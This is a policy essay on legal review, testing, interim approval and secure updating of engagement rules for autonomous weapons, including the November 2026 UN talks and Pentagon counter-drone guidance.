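Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Reviewers examine the weapon and its expected use, not each shot. The engagement rule largely determines what an automated weapon hits, so reviewers need the rule and the test results as well as a description of the missile.

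Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service plans to buy or modify an autonomous weapon, but it does not define "modify". A captain who changes a time limit from 60 seconds to 50 cannot wait for a lawyer in Washington. The directive is more specific about the senior review, which officials must repeat if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. Exempt defensive weapons do not need the senior review, but this list is a sensible guide to when a lawyer should look again.

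Reviewers can reduce the work by approving a range of settings in advance. The division for Rule 7 might look like this (the values are invented).

| Change | Legal review | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit cut from 60 to 50 seconds, within an approved range of 30 to 60 | No new review | Consistency check and replay |
| Area K extended across an air route | New review | Replay of local traffic, then simulation |
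| Slow drones added as a target class | New review | The full sequence |
| An unanswered IFF challenge now counts as proof of an enemy | New review | The full sequence |
| No change to the rule, but the enemy has begun copying friendly signals | Review the original assumptions | New trials with an opposing team |

People are most likely to forget the last row, because nobody has edited anything.

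### Certification before purchase and the case for speed

Testing has more influence before an armed force buys a weapon, while the buyer can still refuse it. *Hands on the Trigger* supports early testing through its argument about fielded systems. Gallego asked what would protect troops and civilians if the Pentagon compressed testing. CSIS proposed treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under that proposal, a new version of the software could need approval even if the gun stayed the same.

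The Pentagon has moved to speed up approval of defences against drones. A memorandum signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026 tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. If testing suggests low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. Legal reviewers have about 10 days once they receive the necessary information, according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth later issued a corrected version of the memorandum (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

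Delay can lead to deaths. Suppose that a base without a new defence loses an expected 0.5 lives a month, and that six more months of testing have a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people. Waiting would lose an expected 3 lives and save an expected 5, so the tests are worthwhile. If the chance of finding such a fault is 5 per cent, the tests would save only an expected 2.5 lives, and the base should have the weapon now. But nobody knows the chance of a fault before testing, and officials under pressure can easily assume that it is small.

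Interim approval is a reasonable compromise if it comes with narrow limits on place, hours and targets. The label "low risk" needs care because 30 trials without an error cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. The memorandum also directs the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This avoids pointless work, but an enemy's new trick can create a new risk without any change to the weapon. Evidence from one base may also not apply to another. Few airliners fly near a desert range, so a rule that never wrongly matched an aircraft there may do so every week beside an airport.

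The Pentagon's buying model for autonomous weapons also relies on performance in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter saying that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems grow and which the department cuts. Combat is a good test against real countermeasures but a poor way to detect rare errors, since 200 engagements without a mistake only put an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the error rate. A weapon may therefore hit people wrongly before there is enough evidence to show how often it makes mistakes.

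Shorter testing before purchase makes monitoring afterwards more important, and the Pentagon's monitoring looks weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that congressional auditors at GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The division that helps manage education on the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

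### The UN talks of November 2026

International law is unlikely to settle these questions soon. States met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

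The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before.

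The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ship's defence against missiles would probably be restricted rather than banned, but experts would have to decide what "unpredictable" means. A warning distance chosen at random each morning is unpredictable to an attacker, but the captain knows the day's setting and lawyers have reviewed the whole range.

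### Who may change a rule, and how the weapon checks

The approved range also helps decide who may edit a rule in the field. Anybody on watch should be able to stop the weapon. The captain can change values within the range, but any change outside it goes back to the people who tested and reviewed the rule. Tightening a rule should be easier than loosening it, but tightening still needs a record and an alarm, because a mistaken or malicious prohibition can leave a ship defenceless.

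Digital signatures can protect rule updates against forgery. The approving office uses a secret key to compute a code from the rule file, and the weapon checks the code with a matching public key. Changing even one digit in the file makes the check fail. An enemy who captures the weapon gets only the public key, which can't be used to create signatures. This is safer than IFF, where a captured transponder may hold the secret key.

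The weapon should refuse any rule set older than the one it has, even if the signature is valid, because an adversary could resend an old version that the office signed, perhaps one with a known weakness. Requiring signatures from both the test team and the commander makes it harder for one dishonest person, or someone with one stolen key, to introduce a bad rule. If an update fails a check, the weapon should keep its present rules and alert the crew.

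Signatures do not catch honest mistakes either. After each update, the weapon can run a few hundred stored tracks with its launchers locked and compare its decisions with the expected ones. The crew should then see the new version number and a plain list of what changed. If programmers used AI to write the update, a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any change to safety-critical functions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record which AI models they used.

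### When the adversary has learned the rules

An enemy who has learned a limit often shows it by staying just outside that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 kilometres from a ship, and one drone in ten normally turns away between 5 and 5.5 kilometres. Then eight of the next ten turn away there. If the drones choose their routes independently, the chance of at least eight doing so is less than one in two million. They might share a preset route for some innocent reason, but until somebody has checked, the commander should assume that the limit is no longer secret.

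When a rule is exposed, the first step is to work out what the enemy can do with it. Knowing the warning distance may be of little use to them, but a condition for automatic fire could help an attacker get through or stage an incident. The commander can suspend automatic fire under the exposed rule, if the crew can cope without it, and load a replacement that has already passed testing and legal review. Writing a new rule during an attack would mean skipping most of these checks. Every unit that uses the same rule needs the replacement, and friendly pilots need to know about any change to their return routes.

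Moving a threshold slightly does not help for long, because the enemy can find the new one in the same way. Replacing the threshold with a condition on the predicted impact point works better. The commander should also re-examine recent engagements, since the enemy may have provoked some of them to learn the limits.

Capturing a working weapon helps an enemy more than observing one, because the enemy can then run thousands of private trials against it and look for the one-in-a-million case that the testers missed. Changing the IFF keys and the rule values does not repair a flaw in the software that processes the tracks, so engineers have to run the same search on their own copy to try to find the flaw first. Replacement rules stored aboard a captured ship are lost with it, which is a reason to keep some of them ashore.
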